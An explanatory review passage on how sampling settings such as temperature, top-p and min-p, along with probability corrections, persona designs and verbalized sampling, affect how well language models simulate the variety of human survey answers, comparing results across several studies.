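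Lee and Wang tested the overall effect with three open models. They gave each persona a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had the model fill in another. They compared the resulting correlations between questionnaires with those among 2,058 real people. The table shows the average error in the correlations for six pairs of questionnaires.

| Model | Default temperature | Default + 0.2 | Default + 0.4 |
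|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.254 | 0.334 | 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.228 | 0.275 | 0.314 |

The default temperatures were 1.0 for Gemma and 0.8 for the other two. Each simulated correlation came from only 40 respondents, so chance accounts for part of these errors. Still, the error grew with every increase in temperature in all three models. The added noise may have corrected some exaggerated correlations, but it increased the error in the others by more.

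## What happened when researchers raised the temperature?

After finding that GPT-4's answers varied too little at a temperature of 1, Wang and colleagues collected new answers at 1.2 and 1.4. They did this for four of their groups (Black women, Black men, White women and White men), with 100 answers at each setting. They compared the new answers with those of real group members on the same four measures of variety.

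At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 stopped writing coherent sentences. One answer contained "fon resir' potions cutramTes frequently sandwiched", and Wang and colleagues did not test higher temperatures. The share of rare word sequences reached the human level only at this setting, but nonsense raises that share. Judged by this measure alone, the setting would have looked successful even though the answers were useless. The two embedding measures and the number of rating points in use stayed below the human level even at 1.4.

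Wang and colleagues consider a higher temperature better than the default, but not a solution. At 1.2, the top of the usable range, every measure of variety was still below the human level. Very short answers remain usable at higher temperatures, but they gained little from the increase too. Murthy and colleagues went up to 2.0 with colour codes and one-word choices, and found a slight gain on one task and a slight loss on the other.

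### Does a higher temperature help every group equally?

A higher temperature could make outputs about every group more varied and still leave those about some groups more uniform than others. Lee (2025) tested this in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* using GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4 that also accepts images.

Lee showed the model computer-generated faces instead of naming a race or gender. The faces come in sets that share features and expression, so the Black face and the White face in a set differ mainly in apparent race. Lee used 15 sets of men and 15 sets of women, 60 faces in all. The model wrote 50 stories of about 50 words for each face, or 3,000 at each setting. Lee then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of stories about the same group, such as Black women.

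The table shows how much more alike the stories about Black people were than those about White people, and how much more alike the stories about women were than those about men. Differences are in standard deviations of similarity at each temperature setting. A negative number means the reverse, for example that stories about White people were more alike.

| Setting | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
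| Temperature 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Top-p 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Top-p 1 | 0.16 | 0.43 |

The race gap shrank as the temperature rose, and it reversed at a temperature of 2. The gender gap grew until the temperature reached 1.5, and it never closed. Setting the temperature to 1.5 would have removed nearly all of the racial bias but made the gender bias worse.

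The reversal at a temperature of 2 is less certain than Lee's significance tests suggest. A temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 are both defaults, so those two rows are separate runs of the same setting. The gender gap was 0.43 both times, but the race gap was 0.25 in one run and 0.16 in the other. Lee's standard error for the race gap is only about 0.002, because the calculation treats hundreds of thousands of overlapping pairs almost as if they were independent. If two runs at one setting can differ by 0.09, then neither 0.05 nor −0.06 is clearly different from zero. A safer conclusion is that the race gap disappears at high temperatures.

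The difference between groups may disappear at a temperature of 2 only because the stories become nonsense. In all four groups, the stories became less alike as the temperature rose to 1.5, but more alike again at 2. Lee does not explain this reversal. Roush and colleagues saw stories from other models become word salad at 2. If that happened here too, the embedding program may have placed the stories close together because they were all nonsense, which need not differ between groups.

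Lee writes in a heading that raising top-p increased overall uniformity, but writes in the text below it that uniformity decreased. The decrease is almost certainly correct, since a higher top-p lets the model choose from more tokens. Lee's fitted models also support a decrease. At a top-p of 0.2, the choice of faces accounted for 57 percent of the variation in similarity, compared with 9 percent at 1. We would expect this if, at 0.2, the model writes nearly the same story every time for the same face.

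The race gap was among the smallest at the setting where the stories were most uniform. A gap in variety can shrink because both groups have lost variety. Lee's study also has no human stories for comparison, so it does not show whether any setting came close to the variety of real people.

### Survey answers at temperatures up to 1

Multiple-choice answers leave less room for nonsense, and researchers can compare them with human answers option by option. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Ten persona prompts described men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. The model answered each question 500 times per persona.

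They also tested OpinionGPT, which is the same model with a separate set of extra weights for each group. Its developers trained each set on 10,000 to 20,000 examples from Reddit forums, such as AskAGerman, where members of the group answer questions. OpinionGPT therefore needs no persona prompt.

Williams and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.6 to 1. They rescaled the answers to every question to run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible variance is 0.25. Distance measures how far the simulated answers would have to move to match the human ones, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible match.

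| Temperature | Persona prompt: distance | Persona prompt: variance | OpinionGPT: distance | OpinionGPT: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.235 | 0.068 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.7 | 0.230 | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.106 |
| 0.8 | 0.224 | 0.073 | 0.205 | 0.108 |
| 0.9 | 0.219 | 0.075 | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| 1.0 | 0.213 | 0.078 | 0.192 | 0.112 |

With persona prompts, the variance rose by 15 percent but stayed below the human level at every setting. OpinionGPT's variance was often higher than people's, so it overstated how much the members of a group disagree. For liberals and conservatives, though, the answers varied too little with both methods.

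A higher temperature also reduced modal collapse. At 0.9, the setting for the main analysis, the persona prompts still produced the same answer 500 times in a row on 6 to 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group, compared with 0 to 7 for OpinionGPT. But a higher temperature also led to more invalid answers, which matched none of the options. At 0.9, these made up 5 to 6 percent of answers with persona prompts and 6 to 14 percent with OpinionGPT. Among people, the share without a valid answer was at most 3 percent. Williams and colleagues chose 0.9 as a compromise between modal collapse and invalid answers.

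Variance rose surprisingly little. If a model splits its answers 90/10 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes the split to 97.5/2.5 and cuts the variance by 73 percent. Over the same range, the variance with persona prompts changed by only 13 percent, so moderately lopsided splits like 90/10 must have been uncommon. Phi-3 was probably close to certain on many questions and close to undecided on others, with the undecided ones accounting for most of the variance at any temperature.

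Some of the variance came from the order of the answer options rather than from temperature or opinion. Williams and colleagues reversed the order in half of the runs. Phi-3 tended to pick options near the end of the list, so the reversal moved its average answer by about 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. Mixing two equal sets of answers whose averages are 0.21 apart adds (0.21 / 2)², or about 0.011, to the variance. This is slightly more than the increase from raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.

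The fall in distance also needs caution, because a model can score better on this measure just by spreading its answers evenly. Suppose 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of people choose the five points of a scale. A model that always answers 4 has a distance of 0.30 from them. A model that picks one of the five points at random has a distance of only 0.10, although its answers contain no information about the question. Part of the improvement at higher temperatures may come from answers being spread more evenly in this way.

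### Why temperature sometimes changes almost nothing

The effect was even smaller in *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The human data came from 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile, who had rated on a scale from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four situations, such as doing well in an exam. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered each question 190 times for each nationality.

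The researchers turned the entropy of the answers into an effective number of categories,

N = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of answers at point i. This is the number of equally popular answers that would have the same entropy. It was 4.9 for Americans and 5.3 for Mexicans and Chileans. The averages for the six models were 2.8, 3.3 and 3.2.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues then raised each model's temperature to the highest setting at which its output was still coherent. The effective number of categories did not change significantly in four of the six models. The exceptions were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 32B, and Qwen's answers spread out the most.

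The extra variety made Qwen's answers less accurate. At the default temperature, it correctly portrayed Latin Americans as more expressive overall than European Americans, but at the higher temperature it reversed the order. Using the same temperature for every group can do this because each group's average moves by a different amount. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one group a 98 percent chance of answering 5 and a 2 percent chance of answering 1, for an average of 4.92. It gives another group a 90 percent chance of answering 5 and a 10 percent chance of answering 4, for an average of 4.90. At a temperature of 2, the first group's average falls to 4.50 and the second's to 4.75.

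Raising the temperature lowered Qwen's score for agreement with human patterns by three points and changed the other five models' scores by at most one. Questioning the Mexican and Chilean personas in English instead of Spanish had a larger effect, raising all six models' scores by one to four points. Other errors remained at both temperatures. The European Americans in the human data expressed emotions such as pride and anger more strongly than friendliness and guilt, but all six models showed the reverse.

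Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, also found next to no effect, but they lowered the temperature. They considered values above 1 unsuitable because earlier research had found that such values added little variety and made outputs less coherent. Their human data came from 29 tests that organisations had run on UXtweak, a research platform for designers. Across the 78 tasks in these tests, 2,073 participants had chosen the visual design they liked best.

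Kuric and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's choices differed significantly from people's in 44 percent of the tasks at a temperature of 1, and in 41 percent at 0.2. Entropy, on a scale where 1 means an even split between the designs, was 0.93 at a temperature of 1, 0.94 at 0.2 and 0.86 among people. At both settings, the model spread its choices more evenly than people did, while people had clearer favourites.

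The temperature did not matter because of how Kuric and colleagues collected the answers. Their main prompt described the whole audience and requested the answers of 20 people at once, so the variety came from within the list, which can contain different answers even if the model writes the same list every time. When they described one person per prompt, the entropy was only 0.28, and the choices differed from people's in 91 percent of the tasks, but they did not vary the temperature in that set-up. Their result therefore does not apply to most simulations, which question one persona at a time and depend on random draws for variety.

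### Varied answers from the wrong people

In Lee and Wang's study, correlations between questionnaires became less accurate with every increase in temperature. Lee and Wang found a more effective way to spread the answers out. They used the Maximization Scale, six questions about whether a person searches for the best option or settles for a good one. Each question has five answers to choose from, so the entropy can be at most 2.32 bits.

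Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B gave answers with an average entropy of 1.24 bits, concentrated on a few options whatever the temperature. Lee and Wang then gave each simulated respondent one real person's answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire. With the temperature unchanged, this raised the entropy to 2.01 bits, compared with 2.20 for people. The effective number of categories rose from about 2.4 to 4.0, compared with 4.6 for people.

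The simulated population's scores had nearly the right spread, but individual scores showed almost no relationship to those of the real people they were supposed to represent. Lee and Wang compared each simulated respondent's score on the scale with the corresponding real person's score. The correlation averaged −0.02 when the model had seen that person's answers to one other questionnaire, and 0.03 when it had seen their answers to 14 others.

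This scale was the worst case. Across 19 traits, the correlation averaged 0.42 when the model had seen 14 questionnaires, and reached 0.82 for one measure of conscientiousness. All these figures come from samples of 40 people. A realistic spread on a question is therefore weak evidence that the simulated differences are real, whether it comes from a richer prompt or a higher temperature.

### Correlations and stability

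OpinionGPT also poorly reproduced the correlations between questions. Williams and colleagues sampled the models' answers at a temperature of 0.9, calculated how each pair of questions correlates across the ten groups' average answers, and compared the resulting pattern with the human one. The patterns from two random halves of the human sample had a correlation of 0.999 with each other. OpinionGPT's pattern had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human one, compared with 0.16 for persona prompts. OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompts to people's answers on single questions but did slightly worse on the correlations between questions, although ten groups are few for such a comparison.

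*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* is the only one of these studies that raised the temperature and measured both the links between answers and the stability of those answers. Its human data come from three American surveys. In the first, 622 people answered 14 questions on issues such as climate and taxes, and most of them answered again ten days later. The others are the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 participants, and a survey in which 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

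The researchers gave Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B each participant's demographic profile, party and ideology. The models' simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 3.2 times as strongly correlated as people's. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which was given only the first survey, the correlation was 4.6 times as strong. It answered all of a persona's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent with one another. Across the three models, party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance as it does among people.

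The researchers then tried several remedies on the two open models, including temperatures of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, an instruction not to follow a single party line, and invented life stories. The table shows results for the first survey. Before comparing the methods, they adjusted each one's answers so that the totals within each party matched those of a separate human sample. Reliability and the strength of correlations between unrelated issues are shown relative to the values for people, so the ideal is 1.

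| Answers from | Error in correlations | Reliability | Strength of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, ordinary persona | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Qwen, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, latent-predisposition persona | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Gemma, ordinary persona | 2.64 | 0.98 | 2.03 |
| Gemma, higher temperature | 2.51 | 0.90 | 1.92 |
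| Gemma, latent-predisposition persona | 1.84 | 1.24 | 1.30 |

Raising the temperature on Qwen reduced the error in the correlations, but it did so by adding noise. The correlations went from somewhat too strong to somewhat too weak, and reliability fell from 52 to 34 percent of the human level. With all the remedies together, reliability on Qwen ranged from 33 to 59 percent. Temperature only partly explains the low reliability, since the ordinary persona was already at 52 percent.

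Over ten days, real people moved from one side of a question's midpoint to the other in 8 percent of cases. With these remedies, Qwen's simulated respondents did so in 15 to 18 percent of cases when asked the same question twice. Because of this low reliability, a company that used the simulated respondents to track opinion over time would report changes of mind that never happened.

Gemma's answer probabilities were much more concentrated. Raising the temperature made Gemma only slightly less reliable, and the correlations were still nearly twice as strong as people's.

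### Lasting differences instead of random ones

The researchers' own method creates lasting differences between simulated people and then makes each person's answers less random. It adds three things to the ordinary persona:

- a level of interest in politics, which is high for 25 percent of personas, medium for 35 percent and low for 40 percent;
- a random degree of importance for each of six values, such as tradition and security;
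- statements about particular issues, for example that the person is somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people with the same general politics.

The statements about issues are random, but they reflect a finding from political science that people with little interest in politics form their opinions issue by issue. Personas with high interest therefore never depart from their party's line. Those with medium interest agree with it on 48 percent of issues, and those with low interest on 19 percent.

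Next, the researchers lower the temperature, although the usual remedy is to raise it. They apply a temperature of 0.15 to the probabilities of the answer options, which turns a 60/40 split into 94/6. Each simulated person then gives the same answer nearly every time, but the group's answers still vary because the personas differ. Finally, the researchers adjust the answers to match published totals, either for the whole population or for each party. No persona includes a real person's answers to the survey.

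Random answers alone can lower the error in correlations, so the fairest comparison is between equally reliable methods. At 90 percent of human reliability, the error on the first survey with Qwen was 1.65 for the new method and 2.15 for the best alternative. The new method had the lowest error in all six combinations of the two open models and three surveys, though its error was still higher than the error between two samples of people. Without the low temperature, its reliability on Qwen fell to 54 percent of the human level.

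To test how much of this success was due to the language model, the researchers ran a control in which they applied the random differences directly to the ordinary persona's answer probabilities instead of putting them into the prompt. On Qwen, the error at human-level reliability was then 1.74, almost as low as with the full method, so most of the improvement there came from statistical structure that the researchers had supplied. On Gemma, the error was 2.46, compared with 1.70 for the full method, so Gemma itself contributed much more.

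The method also needs a phrase naming each issue and published totals for the population, and the researchers tested it only on American political questions. Many closed models do not provide the answer probabilities that the low-temperature step requires. On GPT-6.1 Sol, where the researchers had to skip that step, the method did better than the alternatives when they matched totals for the whole population but worse when they matched totals by party. Simulated respondents also overreacted to news-style messages. Messages that shifted real opinion by 0.10 standard deviations shifted Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64 and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

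### Why the studies disagree

Raising the temperature has a different effect below 1 than above it. A temperature below 1 concentrates the model's answers, and raising it toward 1 undoes this. The averages can improve along with the spread, as they did for Abels and colleagues. Above 1, the answers become more random than the model's own probabilities imply. All the gains that Williams and colleagues report came from increases up to 1, while Wang and colleagues tested only increases above 1.

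Even within the same temperature range, whether raising the temperature helps can depend on the measure. As the temperature rose from 0.8 to 1, Phi-3's answers to single questions moved closer to people's, but Lee and Wang's correlations became less accurate for both Llama and Qwen. The models and questions differ, but the results are compatible because randomness can correct the spread of answers to each question while weakening the correlations between answers to different questions.

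The two studies that measured correlations are harder to reconcile. Both used Qwen 3.8 27B, but a higher temperature reduced the error in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* and increased it in Lee and Wang's study. The difference may come from how strong the correlations were at the start. The political opinions in *Latent-Predisposition Personas* were too strongly correlated, so weakening every correlation brought many of them closer to the human value. Lee and Wang measured correlations between psychological questionnaires, which may have been less exaggerated. Their samples were also small, so chance may have had a larger effect on their results.

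When researchers questioned two open models twice at higher temperatures, both gave less stable answers. Whether that is a fault depends on how stable the answers were at lower temperatures. In the ten-day survey, most of Gemma's simulated respondents changed sides less often than real people do, and with the latent-predisposition method they did so in only 0.4 percent of cases. A little more randomness would have brought those rates closer to those of real people.

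## Do other sampling settings or corrected probabilities work better?

Providers have been withdrawing the temperature setting from the models they host, usually together with top-p, and by late 2026 researchers could no longer change it on several leading models. Some alternatives need even more access to the model than temperature does, while others only require changing the prompt.

### Which hosted models still accept a temperature?

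Researchers usually reach a hosted model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature or top-p can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts both. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, documents the same kind of error for Claude Fable 5.1 when the value differs from the default.

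Google deprecated both settings in July 2026 (Google, 2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any custom value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Whether OpenAI's models accept the settings depends on reasoning, the text that many newer models write for themselves before they answer. GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature only when reasoning is off. GPT-5.5 uses medium reasoning by default, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), and a user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that it therefore rejects a temperature that GPT-5.4 would accept.

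| Model | Response to a custom temperature or top-p |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accepts it |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can return an error |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Returns an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignore it |
| GPT-5.4 | Accepts it if reasoning is off |
| GPT-5.5 | Returns an error by default |

A temperature setting that is silently ignored can mislead researchers more than one that returns an error. Someone who tried to raise the temperature of Gemini 3.6 Flash from 0 to 2 would receive normal answers, see no change in variety, and might conclude that temperature doesn't matter. Researchers can check for this by requesting the same short story several times at a temperature of 0. If the stories differ as much as they do at 1, the setting probably has no effect.

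Reasoning also changes where the variety in a model's answers comes from. The probability of an answer is now an average over all the reasoning texts the model might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning).

Suppose 70 percent of the reasoning texts lead to yes and 30 percent to no, and that the model follows its reasoning 99 percent of the time. Over many runs, it answers yes about 70 percent of the time. But after any single reasoning text, it gives one answer a probability of 99 percent, which looks like near-certainty. A researcher has to run the model many times to measure how often it gives each answer. Raising the temperature for the final answer alone would mostly make the model contradict its own reasoning, and raising it for the reasoning as well could produce the nonsense that high temperatures cause in long texts.

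Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 automatically adjust when and how much they reason, and users can't turn reasoning off. People who run an open model such as Qwen or Gemma on their own computers still control every setting.

### Min-p sampling

Top-p can't add variety to a model's answers, because it only removes tokens. Lee's stories accordingly became more alike as top-p fell. A newer setting, min-p, also only removes tokens, but its purpose is to make higher temperatures usable. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The software

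1. finds the probability of the most likely token;
2. multiplies it by a fixed fraction, for example 0.1;
3. discards every token whose probability is below the result;
4. rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws a token.

If the most likely token has a probability of 0.8, the threshold is 0.08. If its probability is only 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.005, so the sampler keeps more tokens when the model is uncertain.

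Min-p's advantage over top-p is clearest in the earlier example, where one suitable token has a probability of 99 percent and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the rest. At a temperature of 2, the suitable token's probability falls to about 4 percent. A top-p of 0.9 then keeps roughly 45,000 of the unsuitable tokens to reach 90 percent of the total probability. Min-p removes all 50,000, because the suitable token is still more than 2,000 times as likely as each of them.

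On a survey question with a short answer scale, min-p either has no effect or removes minority opinions. In the constructed example, persona A's probabilities for the five answers were 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.80 and 0.10. At a temperature of 1, a min-p fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.08, which removes the neutral answer and both disagreeing ones. The variance falls from 0.37 to 0.10. At a temperature of 2, all five answers pass the threshold, so min-p changes nothing.

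The effect of min-p also depends on whether the software applies it before or after temperature. If temperature comes first, min-p keeps a token when its score is within T × ln(1/m) of the highest score, where T is the temperature and m is the min-p fraction. With m = 0.1, that limit is 2.3 at a temperature of 1 and 4.6 at 2. If min-p comes first, the limit stays at 2.3, and a higher temperature only evens out the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

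The reported benefits of min-p in free text are disputed. *Turning Up the Heat* reports that min-p produced better quality and diversity than existing methods across several benchmarks, that human raters preferred it, and that its advantage over top-p grew at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-analysed the evidence and found that min-p did not improve quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. With 95 percent confidence intervals, min-p was largely indistinguishable from other samplers in the original data.

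The arithmetic supports the narrower claim that min-p keeps out nonsense at temperatures where top-p fails. But the re-analysis gives good reason to doubt that the resulting text is better or more varied than text from ordinary sampling at a moderate temperature. Neither paper tests whether min-p brings a persona's answers closer to those of a real group. Even if min-p allowed Wang and colleagues to raise GPT-4's temperature beyond 1.4 without losing coherence, the added variety would still consist of the model's own less likely wordings and opinions.

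Another way to protect long answers is to randomise only the idea. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes intent-factored generation, in which a model writes a short plan at a temperature of 1.2 and then turns it into a full answer at the default temperature. For a simulated respondent, the plan could be an opinion and the full answer its explanation. These opinions might still not match those of a real group.

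### Widening the spread without moving the average

On an ordered scale, the correction that Abels and colleagues propose avoids one of temperature's main faults, the drift of the average towards the middle. They have the model answer with a single number and read the probability of every permitted number directly, so they need no random draws. Write p_k for the probability of option k and r_k for its value on the scale. The corrected probability is

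q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k).

The first factor is ordinary temperature. The second shifts probability towards higher answers if β is positive and lower answers if it is negative. For any temperature, exactly one value of β restores the original average, and a simple numerical search can find it. Of all the distributions with that average, the corrected one is closest to the temperature-adjusted one in KL divergence.

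The table applies the correction to persona A.

| Persona A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 1% | 3% | 6% | 80% | 10% | 3.95 | 0.37 |
| T = 2 | 5.8% | 10.0% | 14.2% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 3.67 | 1.14 |
| T = 2, β = 0.29 | 2.6% | 5.9% | 11.2% | 54.6% | 25.7% | 3.95 | 0.83 |
| T = 5, β = 0.44 | 4.1% | 7.9% | 14.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% | 3.95 | 1.20 |

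At a temperature of 2, the correction more than doubles the variance and leaves the average at 3.95. Matching the variance of 1.20 among the imaginary people requires a temperature of 5 with the correction, compared with about 2.1 without it. But the correction preserves only the average, so results reported as percentages would still change with the temperature. The share of persona A that agrees or strongly agrees falls from 90 to 74 percent, and "strongly agree" overtakes "agree" as the most common answer.

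The correction also preserves any error in the average. Persona B is the mirror image of A, with an average of 2.05. The gap between them stays at 1.90 at every temperature, although the real gap in the example is 0.60. Raising the temperature without the correction would have narrowed it. The correction therefore suits a model that has the right group averages but too little variety within each group. It doesn't fix exaggerated or missing differences between groups.

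### Personas built from values

For that reason, Abels and colleagues also try to improve the averages with what they call value-based personas. They build these from the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which cover matters such as religion, authority and national pride. A language model turns each possible answer into one sentence beginning with "You". The researchers then pick a real participant from the World Values Survey and combine the ten sentences that match this person's answers into a persona.

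The sentences also have to limit what the model infers from them. For example, a person who opposes homosexuality may not be conservative about everything else. When the researchers left out the instruction to guard against such inferences, the simulated answers became less accurate. This is indirect evidence that models exaggerate differences between people by inferring a stereotype from a single fact.

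The test used 35 other questions from the same survey and 12 models from five families: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT 5.4 and Gemini. Nine of the ten countries lie at the edges of the map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan), and the United Kingdom represents the Western countries whose views models reproduce best. Abels and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all of a country's personas and compared the result with the country's real average.

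For most pairs of model and country, value-based personas gave a smaller error than naming the country or describing people's demographics. The gains were largest for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana. Showing the model the same participants' raw answers as examples worked much less well than the written sentences. One of the ten questions, on materialist and postmaterialist priorities, improved the results for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

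Temperatures below 1 made the country averages less accurate. These include 0.3, which an earlier simulation study used, and 0, which is equivalent to the common shortcut of taking the model's most likely answer.

Value-based personas also gave more varied answers than country prompts, but their answers still varied much less than real people's. The correction is meant to close this gap. For each question, Abels and colleagues used the temperature that worked best on the other 34, so that no question influenced its own temperature. The correction brought the spread of answers much closer to the human spread and left the averages unchanged.

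That is a stronger result than any from raising the temperature alone, because the researchers did not tune the setting on the answers they were predicting. The method still requires a survey of the same kind of population, both to build the personas and to choose the temperature. All the questions came from the World Values Survey, whose patterns are well known and may be unusually easy for a model to reproduce. Using a single temperature also doesn't separate questions that divide people from those on which they agree, a distinction GPT-4.1 made poorly in the Baltimore survey.

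Limited access to a model's probabilities is another obstacle. A researcher could estimate a closed model's option probabilities by asking the same question many times, but an option that never appears gets an estimate of zero, which stays zero when raised to any power. The correction therefore fails where the model's answers are most uniform. It also needs the options to have a meaningful order, which they don't in a question about the best political party.

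The correction widens each persona's probabilities separately, so, like a higher temperature, it adds randomness rather than lasting differences between people. Abels and colleagues present the method as a way to predict populations, not individuals.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling requires neither a temperature setting nor access to the model's probabilities. The 2025 paper of that name, which attributed uniformity partly to raters' preference for typical text, proposes asking the model for several answers and a probability for each. *Gacha Decoding* gives a version of the prompt that asks for a set number of responses, each with an estimated probability from 0 to 1, and ends with the instruction "Randomly sample the responses from the full distribution." In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model writes five jokes about coffee,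 and ordinary software then picks one at random according to the probabilities the model gave.

For a survey question, the model can state what percentage of people would choose each option. The random draw from those percentages then takes place outside the model, so the method works even when the model would give the same answer every time.

However, the items in a model's list are not independent draws. Jang, Kim and Lee, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o write lists of 20 outcomes meant to follow a given distribution. The proportions were nearly perfect, but the order hardly changed across ten separate requests, with correlations of at least 0.96. For a fair coin, the model alternated between heads and tails.

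Such a list can be useful for estimating shares, but repeating the request adds little. Pooling the lists can also give a misleading measure of variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tests prompts that request 2, 8 or 32 different answers at once and calculates the entropy of all the answers together. A model that wrote the same 32 answers every time would look varied on a measure like this.

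Some prompts ask for answers that differ from one another, rather than answers in the correct proportions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences among model answers. When all the candidate answers express similar values, raters can't show that they would have preferred something else. The model therefore generates the candidates together so that they differ.

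If a model expresses one view 80 percent of the time, four independent answers will all express that view in 41 percent of cases, and raters then won't see the alternative. Generating the answers jointly can show every rater both views. But if each set of four contains two answers of each kind, counting them suggests an even split instead of 80 to 20. Contrasting answers are useful for finding out what people prefer, which was the purpose of the dataset, but not for estimating how many members of a group hold each view.

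### Does a model describe opinion better than it samples it?

Jang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

TV = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|.

It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the two sets identical.

They first told GPT-4o which distribution to follow, for example A in 70 percent of cases and B in 30 percent. When they requested one answer at a time at a temperature of 1, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time. Across five such tasks, eight prompts that requested single answers, including one that walked the model through a sampling procedure, left average distances of 0.43 to 0.52. Asking for a list of 20 answers or for the probabilities reduced the distance to 0.03.

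The results of this part of the experiment look stronger than they are, because the prompt already contained the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. The more informative test used 100 questions from Pew surveys, each with a five-point scale, and the model had to supply the percentages itself. One method gave it 100 personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and collected one answer from each. Another asked once, without a persona, how the American public had answered. A third kept the personas but varied the wording and layout of the prompt. The table shows each method's average distance from the real results, with the third method in the middle column.

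| Model | One answer per persona | Personas with varied prompts | Description of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Descriptions beat ordinary personas with all four models. With GPT-4o, a verbalized-sampling prompt gave practically the same distance as descriptions, 0.23. Personas modelled on the people who had actually answered each question did no better than ordinary personas, at 0.48, so the composition of the personas does not explain their worse results. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were still closer to the truth than its personas, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

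The repeated answers explain much of the difference. Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and the answer never changed for 57 percent of the question-persona pairs. Merely spreading the answers out improves the score, as it does with the distance measure that Williams and colleagues used. In the earlier example, where 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of people choose the five options, an even split has a total variation distance of only 0.20. Although GPT-4o's 0.22 is a large improvement over 0.46, it may not be much better than guessing.

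Jang and colleagues also tested descriptions only for the American public as a whole. Persona prompts fail because the model is nearly certain of one answer, and this applies to any group, so descriptions would probably recover some of the variety within groups too. It is less clear that they would get the differences between groups right, because a model asked to describe a group may rely on the same stereotypes as a model asked to imitate one. Descriptions also can't be used to study how attitudes correlate, because percentages for each question don't show which answers belong to the same person.

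Jang and colleagues propose the method in the middle column for researchers who need an answer from every simulated person. Each request shuffles the options, uses one of three phrasings of the question, and varies where the persona appears in the prompt. On 13 of the questions, this reduced GPT-4o's distance by 0.106. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced it by 0.016, and changing top-p made almost no difference. Altering only spaces, punctuation and opening words reduced it by 0.014, so the gain depended on changing the order and phrasing.

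Some of the added variety reflected real differences between Democrats and Republicans. Over 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and real party gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The simulated gap had the right direction on 76 percent of the questions, up from 64 percent, but that is a difference of only three questions.

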